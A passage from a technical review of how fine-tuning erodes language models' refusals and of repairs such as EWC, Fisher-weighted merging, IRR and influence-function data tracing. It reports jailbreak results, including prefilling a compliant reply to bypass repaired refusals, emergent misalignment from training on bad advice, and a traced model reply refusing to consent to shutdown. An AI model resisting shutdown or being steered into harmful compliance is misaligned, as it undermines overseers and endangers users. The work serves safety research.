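Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from the sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. Whether the protection is temporary depends on when the projection happens. The table shows the results of several defences in the two-weight example at t = 1, when x has grown to about 1.

| Defence | Safety weight y | Safety loss |
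|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Remove the y component from the first gradient only | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Remove the y component from every gradient | 0 | 0 |
| EWC penalty with λ = 100 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Cleaning the first gradient achieves nothing because it had no y component to begin with. Selecting data by their gradients at the starting model has the same weakness. Projecting every gradient works however strongly the loss curves, as long as y remains the only sensitive direction. SafeAnchor does this within each task. (In practice the guarantee is looser, because an optimiser such as Adam rescales each weight's step after the projection and can reintroduce some of the blocked movement.)

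EWC doesn't need to foresee the path, because it penalises the total distance from the aligned weights. If training never raises the combined loss, then at every point

½ dᵀFd ≤ (fall in the new task's loss) / λ

where F is whatever Fisher estimate the penalty uses. If fine-tuning lowers the task loss from 1.5 to 0.5 and λ is 100, the quadratic cost can't exceed 0.01, whichever way the path bends. The instability theorem still applies to training with the penalty, since the penalty has no gradient at the aligned weights and so doesn't change the first step. But the theorem then describes a very short period. In the example, y grows as t²/2 only until t is about 0.01, when y is still below 0.0001, and the penalty takes over from there.

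Limiting the quadratic penalty is useful only if the penalty reflects the real damage. For the model that refuses 99 times in 100, a limit of 0.01 on the penalty computed with the true Fisher allows the refusal logit to fall by 1.4, which raises the share of harmful requests it answers from 1% to 4%. With the empirical Fisher from recorded refusals, the same limit allows a fall of 14, after which the model would answer practically every harmful request. A diagonal Fisher adds further error because it ignores interactions between weights. A poor Fisher estimate could therefore explain why EWC did badly in the experiments on refusals, which the curvature argument alone doesn't explain.

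### When the Fisher changes during training

Springer and colleagues say static predictions fail because the Fisher changes as the weights move. Its eigenvalues change and its eigenvectors rotate, so a direction that was safe at the start can become dangerous. But their main theorems use a fixed Fisher, evaluated at the aligned weights. In the appendix they let it change, and the rotation subtracts ρt² from the guaranteed drift of ½γt², so the guarantee holds only if γ is more than twice ρ. They therefore prove that the drift comes from the bending of the path. The rotation only makes the effect of that bending harder to predict.

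The flattening and 11-fold re-sharpening that Guo and colleagues measured show how large such changes can be. They also fit poorly with the view that alignment occupies a sharp, brittle region, because refusals collapsed from a state that looked almost flat, within 25 steps (100 examples, five passes, 20 examples per step). An overlap score based on the small starting values could have badly underestimated the risk.

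Guo and colleagues propose that the last layers route harmful requests to refusals, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves the model's recognition of harm intact. They copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the damaged one at the start of the reply, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence for their proposal, because that state includes the results of all the earlier layers, and only a normalisation and the output matrix come after it. Copying it would restore almost the whole preference wherever the damage had occurred. Stronger evidence is that starting the reply with a fixed opening such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples. The damaged model could evidently still complete a refusal once it had begun one, though in the version trained on 256 examples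 the ASR fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

If a sharp last layer were the main cause, training that seeks flat regions should help. Guo and colleagues tested this with ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss, and compared it with LoRA on the models trained on 10,000 safety examples.

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
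|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

ASAM helped, but LoRA, which doesn't aim for flatness, helped more. This suggests that the size or form of the update matters as much as sharpness. Ordinary fine-tuning did most of its damage within the first 100 examples and little after that, so any fourth-power growth must happen very early.

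Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning hardly changes the geometry of the loss on harmful content. They moved a Llama 3 8B chat model's weights along two directions, before and after fine-tuning, and mapped the loss on 32 examples. Fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for everyday instructions. Their measure, one minus a correlation, ignores scale, so the difference would have been zero even if the curvature had become 11 times as large everywhere. Their result is therefore compatible with the sharpening that Guo and colleagues found. It also covers only two directions, and the loss on harmful text doesn't directly measure whether the model refuses.

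If the shape of the Fisher is more stable than its scale, stored directions should stay useful for longer than stored penalties. That would fit SafeAnchor's lead over EWC. EWC also received a new Fisher for each task in that comparison, so refreshing the Fisher between tasks evidently wasn't enough to make the penalty work. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports a related result from a small experiment. A method that stored the full Fisher from the old weights lost more accuracy on the old task than one whose curvature information adapted during training. The researchers suspect the stored Fisher was out of date, although the loss on the old task rose by similar amounts with both methods.

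Updating the Fisher more often would be practical, since SafeAnchor's calculation took about 12 minutes per task in a run of nearly eight hours for three tasks. But a new Fisher describes the model at that moment. If the model has already begun to comply with harmful requests, a Fisher computed from its own replies also measures which parameters matter for that compliance. The penalty should therefore keep measuring distance from the original aligned weights even when it uses a newer Fisher, and the developer still has to check the model's refusals directly.

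## Merging models and restoring safety after fine-tuning

A developer who finds that fine-tuning has damaged a model's refusals usually still has the aligned weights, and can try to merge the two models instead of training again. Merging averages the weights of models with the same architecture. It is also a common way to add a skill to an aligned model, and public model hubs host tens of thousands of merges, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026). A plain average treats every weight alike, whereas a Fisher-weighted average favours, for each weight, the model whose replies are more sensitive to that weight.

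### Multiplying Gaussian beliefs

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, start from the same Gaussian approximation that justifies EWC. For weight j of model i, with trained value θ_ij and diagonal Fisher F_ij, it gives

log p_i(θ_j) = −½ F_ij (θ_j − θ_ij)² + constant

To combine what several models' data imply about the same weight, they multiply the Gaussians, which means adding the logarithms. They also give each model a coefficient λ_i that sets its overall importance. The best value of θ_j maximises the total, so its derivative there is zero:

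Σ_i λ_i F_ij (θ_j − θ_ij) = 0

θ_j = Σ_i λ_i F_ij θ_ij / Σ_i λ_i F_ij

Plain averaging is the special case in which all the Fisher values and coefficients are equal.

Suppose a weight is 1 in a safety-tuned model, with a Fisher value of 9, and 0 in a task model, with a Fisher value of 1. With equal coefficients, Fisher-weighted merging gives 9/10 = 0.9, while plain averaging gives 0.5. If the safety-tuned model refuses so confidently that its Fisher value shrinks to 0.1, the merged value falls to 0.1/1.1 = 0.09, and the safety setting is nearly lost. Plain averaging still gives 0.5, so it would be the better choice in this case.

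The two-reply model shows how this can weaken refusals. Suppose the aligned model refuses with probability 0.99 (a logit of 4.6), and fine-tuning has reduced the other model's probability to 0.5 (a logit of 0). If the developer computes both Fishers on harmful prompts, the fine-tuned model has the larger one, 0.25 against 0.0099, because it is less certain. The Fisher-weighted logit is about 0.18, so the merged model refuses 54% of harmful requests, compared with 91% under a plain average. Raising the aligned model's λ by a factor of 25 would give the two models roughly equal influence on this weight, but it would also pull all the other weights towards the aligned model, including those the new task needs.

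### Practical choices and signs of failure

Matena and Raffel compute each model's Fisher on examples from its own training set, with labels sampled from the model itself. A safety merge would use harmful prompts for the aligned model and task data, such as mathematics problems, for the task model. This avoids giving extra weight to the damaged task model because it is unsure about refusals, but the aligned model's own Fisher is still small.

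The merged value also depends on the relative scale of the two Fishers. In the example above, it drops from 0.9 to 0.08 if the developer sums the squared gradients over 1,000 safety examples and 100,000 task examples instead of averaging them.

Where the Fisher is close to zero in every model, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so Matena and Raffel take the weight from a chosen "target model". They found that this choice made little difference, probably because a weight with a tiny Fisher value hardly affects the outputs. That reasoning fails when a model refuses confidently, so the aligned model is the better default target in a safety merge.

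The models also need a common starting point, partly because the Fisher describes only the neighbourhood of each trained model. Song and Zheng (2026), in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering a layer's hidden units, with matching changes to the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged. Averaging two independently trained networks therefore mixes unrelated units, whereas fine-tuning from a shared start largely keeps the units matched. If the models have separate output layers for their tasks, Matena and Raffel merge only the rest of the network.

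Fisher-weighted averaging mostly gave small gains over plain averaging. On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind as MNLI, BERT scored 63.7% alone. Merging it with a model trained on MNLI raised this to 72.2% with plain averaging and 73.2% with Fisher weights, but the standard deviations between runs were 4.0 and 5.1 points, respectively. Training on MNLI and then on RTE did better than either, at 77.4%. Estimating each model's Fisher information from only 256 examples still gave 72.7%. None of the experiments measured safety.

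If the aligned model's share of the total Fisher, F_safe/(F_safe + F_task), is close to zero for most weights, a safety merge will nearly reproduce the task model, and its ASR will be about as high. If a plain average has a lower ASR at the same utility, that suggests the Fisher weights are doing harm. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging could also cause degenerate text, even when overall performance appeared to improve. ASR doesn't measure this, so developers should also read samples.

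### Merging by gradient matching

Fisher merging does not account for the weights the models started from. To correct this, *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) first defines the target of a merge as the model that would result from training on all the data sets together, starting from the same weights θ₀.

They assume that each fine-tuning run minimised its own loss ℓ_t plus a penalty ½H₀(θ − θ₀)², which pulls the weights back towards the start. The gradient of the total is zero at each trained model θ_t and at the target θ*, which gives

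H₀(θ_t − θ₀) = −∇ℓ_t(θ_t)

H₀(θ* − θ₀) = −Σ_t α_t ∇ℓ_t(θ*)

where α_t is the importance of each data set. Simply adding up the models' changes would reach the target if each loss had the same gradient at θ* as at θ_t. The difference between those gradients is the "gradient mismatch" that makes merging inaccurate. Daheim and colleagues estimate it from the curvature H_t of each loss, as H_t(θ* − θ_t), and solve for the target. For a single weight, the result is

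θ* ≈ θ₀ + Σ_t α_t (H₀ + H_t)(θ_t − θ₀) / (H₀ + Σ_s α_s H_s)

In practice they replace each curvature with a diagonal Fisher. Setting H₀ to zero gives Fisher merging again.

The table applies several methods to the earlier example, assuming that the weight started at 0 and that H₀ and every α are 1. Task arithmetic adds each model's change to the starting weights.

| Method | Merged value, safety Fisher 9 | Merged value, safety Fisher 0.1 |
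|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fisher merging | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gradient matching | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gradient matching keeps much more of the safety setting when the refusal is confident. If the weight moved from 0 to 1 against a penalty of known strength H₀, the safety data must have pushed it there, and the formula includes that push even though the Fisher information is small at the end of training. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the developer has to choose H₀, and the protection depends on that choice. With H₀ = 0.01, the merged value falls back to 0.10.

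The measured gains are again modest. Daheim and colleagues merged RoBERTa models trained on five sets of reviews. Average accuracy was 94.1% with plain averaging, 94.3% with Fisher merging and 94.5% with gradient matching, compared with 95.0% for a model trained on all the data. Task arithmetic scored 94.4% when they tuned its scaling on the test data but only 91.8% without tuning, so gradient matching's main advantage may be that it needs less tuning. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam's squared gradients and also found plain averaging a fairly strong baseline. The handling of very small Fisher values mattered more than the choice between these methods. In Fisher merging, adding a constant of about 10⁻¹⁰ to the averaged Fishers gave accuracies several points higher than raising all values below 10⁻⁶ to that level.

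Daheim and colleagues also used the method to subtract unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting parameter change from the original model. Plain subtraction lowered the share of toxic replies from 15.4% to 13.1%, and weighting by curvature lowered it to 12.8%. In this model, curvature weighting did more to preserve fluency than to reduce toxicity. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 24.9 to 30.3 with plain subtraction but only to 26.9 with curvature weighting. In the larger GPT-J, even plain subtraction barely harmed fluency.

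### Where Fisher merging stands now

Most newer methods work with task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned models and the base model they share. TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts between models, while DARE drops changes at random and rescales the rest. Song and Zheng organise the field around plain averaging, task arithmetic, these sparser variants, mixtures of experts and evolutionary search. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, focuses on the low-rank structure of task vectors and on reducing the computation that evolutionary search needs.

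Fisher merging is now used mainly as a baseline and a source of ideas. *EvoGM* (2026) includes it among the 13 methods it compares with its own evolutionary method. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher–Rao Manifold* (2026) still uses Fisher information, but replaces the weighted average with an approximate average under Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distance by how much the output distribution changes. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reviews technical reports and finds that developers of large models have mostly used simple averages. A plausible reason is the computation Fisher merging requires. By Matena and Raffel's figures, a Fisher merge of two BERT models took about 46 times as much computation as a simple average, nearly all of it to estimate the Fisher information.

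The theory behind merging also promises less for safety than it does for utility. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint of two trained models:

loss(midpoint) ≤ average of the two losses + (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound explains why models that have stayed close together merge well. But if one model refuses harmful requests and the other answers them, the average of their safety losses is already bad, and a merge that meets the bound can still be unsafe.

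### Refusals in merged models

According to *When Skills Meet Safety*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that naively merging specialised models into an aligned one makes it less safe. Choosing which neurons to take from each model can avoid this. *LED-Merging* (2025) chooses them with gradient-based scores, so it is related to Fisher merging. Its merge of a safety-aligned Llama 3 8B with a code model had an attack success rate of 14.75% on HarmBench, compared with 21.50% for the aligned model and 61.25% for the code model. However, the merged model can lose much of its specialised skill. A merge with a mathematics model scored 52.39% on GSM8K, far above the 13.12% of task arithmetic but well below the mathematics model's own 79.00%. TIES-Merging, which uses no gradients, scored 53.01%.

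The size of each model's weight changes can determine which behaviour survives merging. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) used four methods to merge two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to refuse harmful prompts and the other to classify them. Refusal survived every time, while classification was largely destroyed. The two sets of changes were nearly orthogonal, so they didn't oppose each other, but the refusal changes were four to five times as large in each layer. None of the four methods used Fisher information. Fisher weights might have corrected this imbalance, or overcorrected it if the model had learned its refusals confidently.

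Merging an aligned model with its own unaligned starting point carries a more obvious risk of making it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell towards the starting model's level, while scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the starting model, which is already public, but a merge could be less safe than the starting model if it is better at following instructions and more willing than the aligned model to follow harmful ones.

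*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one only in layers where the fine-tuned model has moved away from safe behaviour. It identifies these layers using cosine similarity. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, this reduced harmful outputs more than other defences did, without a significant loss of performance on mathematics or medical questions.

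Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, use Fisher information more directly. They treat merging as movement around an already aligned model and use Fisher-guided constraints to preserve its alignment. They argue that ordinary merging schemes, including Fisher-weighted averaging, can keep the loss low while destroying alignment. This fits the worked example, where Fisher weighting itself removes the refusal.

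Very few studies compare Fisher weights with plain averaging on refusals, so there is no good evidence that Fisher merging keeps a model safer than plain averaging. In a simple experiment, a developer could merge one aligned and one specialised model using equal weights, Fisher weights computed from recorded refusals, Fisher weights computed from sampled replies, and the same Fisher values shuffled within each layer. Sweeping λ for each version would show which has the lowest attack success rate at a given utility.

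### Undoing only the unsafe changes

Merging adjusts every weight. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, instead reset some of a fine-tuned model's weights to their aligned values and keep the rest. Their method, IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), also needs a deliberately unsafe model, which they make by training the aligned one on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. It then has four steps:

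1. Subtract the unsafe model's weights from the aligned model's. The result is a "safety vector", and any fine-tuning change with the opposite sign becomes a candidate for removal.
2. Rank the candidates by the aligned model's diagonal Fisher, computed on the same harmful questions with safe replies that the aligned model wrote.
3. Reset the top-ranked candidates to their aligned values.
4. Adjust the remaining weights to make up for the damage to the new task.

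The last step uses the inverse of H, the curvature on the new task's data. If step 3 removes a change of size d from weight i, step 4 adds to each remaining weight k

−d (H⁻¹)_ki / (H⁻¹)_ii

In the earlier example of two interacting weights, the curvature is 1 for each weight and 0.99 between them. If IRR removes a change of 1 from the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, the new task's loss rises by 0.5 under the quadratic approximation. The formula raises the second weight by 0.99, which reduces the increase to about 0.01.

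Wu and colleagues tested IRR on Llama-2-7B-Chat after full fine-tuning. RESTA, their closest comparison, adds the safety vector to every weight. Each cell gives the percentages of safe replies to harmful queries and to jailbreaks, followed by the score on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 80.1 / 35.3 / 43.1 | 70.0 / 27.4 / 19.0 | 90.1 / 56.2 / 36.9 |
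| RESTA | 99.3 / 77.0 / 41.9 | 98.8 / 78.6 / 14.9 | 98.8 / 88.9 / 33.0 |
| IRR | 99.6 / 79.7 / 42.9 | 99.0 / 81.1 / 19.0 | 98.8 / 85.3 / 37.1 |

IRR restored nearly all of the original model's safety, which was about 99.9% on harmful queries and 83% on jailbreaks, with almost no loss on the new tasks. Safe LoRA, which projects the changes onto a safe subspace, was as safe but cut the mathematics score to 22.6%. (Its published results for Chinese are identical to those for mathematics on every test, almost certainly a copying error.)

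It is unclear how much of this success comes from the Fisher. IRR removed 60% of the candidates for mathematics, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese, and the ranking can't matter very much when most of the candidates are removed. Removing randomly chosen changes lost much more task performance for the same safety. So did ranking by the Fisher without the sign test, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the sign test. Wu and colleagues didn't try keeping the sign test and choosing among the candidates at random. That experiment would be most informative for code, where IRR removed only a tenth of the candidates.

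Leaving out the recalibration step had only a minor effect. Estimating H from 8 task examples worked as well as using 1,000. With 64 examples, IRR repaired a LoRA model in 68 seconds, while the fine-tuning took at least an hour and a half. However, Wu and colleagues didn't compare IRR with an obvious baseline, a simple average of the fine-tuned and aligned models, which brought the ASR below 3% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

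### Steps that avoid the new task's curvature

Bach and colleagues also repair a model after fine-tuning, but they compute no Fisher and don't try to find the weights responsible for safety. Their method raises the model's loss on harmful text while trying to keep its loss on the new task nearly constant. The step is

Δθ = H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the curvature of the loss on data to be retained. This has the same form as an influence function. In the two-weight example, H has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, so if g is equally large along both eigenvectors, the step goes 199 times as far in the direction that hardly affects the new task.

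To keep the calculation feasible, they change only the LoRA weights and approximate H⁻¹ with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from how gradients change over trial steps. Ten steps were enough. Some of them use harmful text, so H partly reflects that text as well as the retained data. Each round takes about seven minutes on one H100 processor, and the full repair takes three rounds.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on everyday instructions from the Dolly dataset and tested them on 382 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. SaLoRA is an alternative that protects safety features during fine-tuning.

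| Model | Original | After LoRA | SaLoRA | Curvature-aware repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The repaired models kept most of what they had learned. Fine-tuning had lowered Llama 3.1's loss on Dolly from 1.9 to 1.2, and the repair raised it only to 1.3. Qwen's mathematics score, which had fallen from 76.4% to 60.2%, recovered to 75.1%. But the repaired refusals were easy to bypass. When the researchers started Llama 3.1's reply with four tokens of a compliant answer, it gave a harmful reply 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

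The results don't show that curvature makes the method work. Bach and colleagues compare it with first-order methods, which use only the gradient, by plotting their paths through weight space, but they don't report how often models give harmful replies after those methods are applied. The published procedure also has a stray minus sign, which as printed would lower the loss on harmful text instead of raising it.

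Every update also shrinks the LoRA weights towards zero, which is a bigger complication. With those weights at zero, the model is the original aligned one, so shrinking them averages the original and fine-tuned models. Shrinking both LoRA matrices by 10% removes 19% of the fine-tuning change. This could explain part of the recovery in safety and mathematics. It would also fit another of the paper's measurements, in which the correlation between Qwen's losses on individual Dolly examples and those of the original model rose from 0.014 to 0.456 during the repair. The missing control is to shrink the LoRA weights, without the curvature step, until the loss on Dolly matches that of the repaired model, and then compare the harmful-reply rates.

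## Tracing behaviour back to training data

Influence functions help to find the training examples responsible when a model's training has gone wrong. An influence function estimates how much a chosen behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The formula divides by the Fisher, so a Fisher value that is too small makes an example look too important.

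### From one example to a change in behaviour

Let R(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the weights that minimise it. If an example z gets extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where L is the loss on that example. At the new minimum θ(ε), the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the rate at which the weights move:

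dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H is the Hessian of R. If f(θ) measures the behaviour, for instance as the log-likelihood of a refusal, the chain rule gives

influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The predicted effect of adding another copy of z is its influence times 1/N, and the predicted effect of removing z is its influence times −1/N.

This derivation assumes that training reached a single minimum, with positive curvature in every direction. Developers of language models usually stop training before reaching a minimum, and H can have zero or negative eigenvalues. In practice, researchers therefore replace H with G + μI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and μ is a small positive damping constant that ensures that the sum has an inverse.

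The Gauss–Newton matrix treats the logits as linear functions of the weights:

G = E[ Jᵀ C J ]

Here J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and C the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For a language model with the usual loss, C depends only on the model's predicted probabilities, not on the recorded token. C is also the covariance of the logit gradients when the token is sampled from the model, so G equals the Fisher. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that this requires summing the loss over tokens, not averaging it, and using tokens sampled from the model for the estimate. The Hessian also contains a term that multiplies prediction errors by the curvature of the logits, which vanishes only if the model fits the data almost perfectly or its logits are linear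 in the weights.

### Why small Fisher values matter most here

EWC multiplies each squared movement by a Fisher value, and merging multiplies each model's weights by one. Influence functions divide. If v_j and λ_j are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Fisher, and g is the gradient of the training example's log-likelihood, then

influence = Σ_j (v_j · ∇f)(v_j · g) / (λ_j + μ)

The table uses the earlier pair of weights, with eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, and a behaviour whose gradient is 1 along both eigenvectors. Example A has a gradient of 1 along the steep direction and 0 along the flat one, and example B has the reverse. The last column shows B's score if the estimate of the small eigenvalue is a hundred times too low.

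| Damping μ | Influence of A | Influence of B | Influence of B with the bad estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Without damping, B scores 199 times as high as A, whereas EWC would penalise movement in A's direction 199 times as heavily as in B's. The division makes sense because moving the weights in a flat direction barely changes the loss on most other examples, so one example can move them a long way. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the benefit as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly. But the division also magnifies any error in the small eigenvalues.

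Damping limits that error. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue, which would be 0.1 in this example. The bad estimate then raises B's score by only 10%. However, damping obscures real differences between flat directions, and very heavy damping gives the same ranking as the plain dot product of the two gradients.

The two-reply model shows both risks. If its training data contain 10,000 replies to a harmful prompt and 9,900 are refusals, it refuses 99% of the time. Adding one compliant reply lowers the log-probability of refusal by 0.0001. The formula predicts the same change. The log-probability gradients are 0.01 for refusal and −0.99 for the new reply, and dividing their product by the true Fisher of 0.0099 gives −1, or −0.0001 after multiplying by 1/N. With the Fisher estimated from refusals alone, the predicted effect is 99 times too large.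 With the true Fisher and a damping of 0.1, it is 11 times too small.

### What an influence function really estimates

The obvious way to check an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure the change. Neural networks often fail this test. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the failure to five differences between the formula and retraining:

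- Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.
- The formula is a linear approximation.
- Software computes the inverse only approximately.

In their experiments the last two differences were much smaller than the others. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

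(average divergence from the model's current predictions) + ε L(z, θ) + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s are the current weights, whether or not training has converged. A negative ε corresponds to removing the example.

For a language model, the divergence is the KL divergence, which is about ½dᵀFd for a small change d. Replacing L with its linear approximation and setting the derivative to zero gives d = −ε(F + μI)⁻¹∇L, which is the influence formula again. An influence function therefore predicts the effect of fine-tuning the finished model slightly on one example, with an EWC penalty that uses the full Fisher and an extra equal penalty on every weight. The Fisher appears inverted in the formula because the weights move less in directions where the penalty is stronger.

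Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks trained on handwritten digits. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss, which were computed in three ways.

| Network | Retrain from the initial weights | Continue from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
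| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations from 20 examples are rough, but the PBRF clearly fits best. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled data. But someone investigating a safety failure usually wants to know whether the model would have behaved better without certain data, and a good match with the PBRF doesn't show that. Retraining without a large group of examples is a more useful test than retraining without a single example, because the effect is more likely to exceed the random variation between training runs.

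### The procedure for a language model

Grosse and colleagues scaled the method up to models with as many as 52 billion parameters. A full analysis has five steps:

1. Choose a differentiable measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular reply.
2. Fit EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Fisher, on the training distribution. This is necessary only once per model.
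3. Compute (G + μI)⁻¹∇f. With EK-FAC, this means rotating ∇f into each layer's fitted axes, dividing each entry by its eigenvalue plus the damping, and rotating back.
4. Compute each training example's gradient, multiply it by the result of step 3, and rank the examples by their scores.
5. Retrain without the highest-ranked examples, and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

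Step 4 takes the most computation, because calculating gradients for a whole pre-training corpus takes about as much as pre-training did. Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the reply, which misses examples related by meaning alone. The other was to compress the results of step 3 for many replies and score them all in one pass through the data.

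They skipped step 5 because retraining took too much compute. Instead, they compared EK-FAC with the PBRF in small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and more accurate than a plain product of gradients.

One of the traced replies was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay. Influence was spread over many sequences. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. Deleting a few texts would therefore probably not remove such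 a behaviour. The study also covers only pre-training, so its results can suggest where a model first picked up a kind of reply, but not how safety training made it more or less likely.

### Which bad advice makes a model misaligned

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) carried out the retraining step in a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used LoRA to train OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples from each of three sets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education. To measure misalignment, they asked the model 44 questions ten times each and had Qwen 3 32B rate every answer from 0 to 9. They counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

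To find the gradient of the behaviour, they sampled answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question. This largely cancels out features that good and bad answers share, such as writing in English. They used EK-FAC to compute influence for the LoRA weights only. Then they removed a fifth of the training data and retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order. Training on all the career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it.

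| Score used to choose the examples | Remove the top 20% | Remove the bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Influence (EK-FAC) | About 40% | Almost 55% |
| Harmfulness (WildGuard) | No significant change | About 47% |

Influence scores therefore revealed differences between examples that WildGuard, the guard model, largely missed. The difference was larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections instead of removing them. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The groups in between followed roughly the same order, so the scores are informative throughout the ranking.

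The most influential advice tends to be blatantly wrong. One high-ranked example tells a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-ranked example recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. To test whether such qualities explain the ranking, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, user vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by EK-FAC did.

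Removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by only five points, probably because every remaining example was also bad advice. Even the least influential examples made the model misaligned when it trained on them alone. Part of the difference between selections arose because the model learned the narrow task better from some than from others. After training on the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

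In an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Yet removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, although it removed fewer bad examples. This suggests that choosing the right bad examples to remove can matter more than identifying all of them.

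The scores were partly specific to the model. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally worked less well than using OLMo's own, and for some pairs of models the rankings of career or education advice were negatively correlated. The correlation between two training runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore can't rely on a small model to find the data that will harm a different one.

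### When removing influential examples doesn't work

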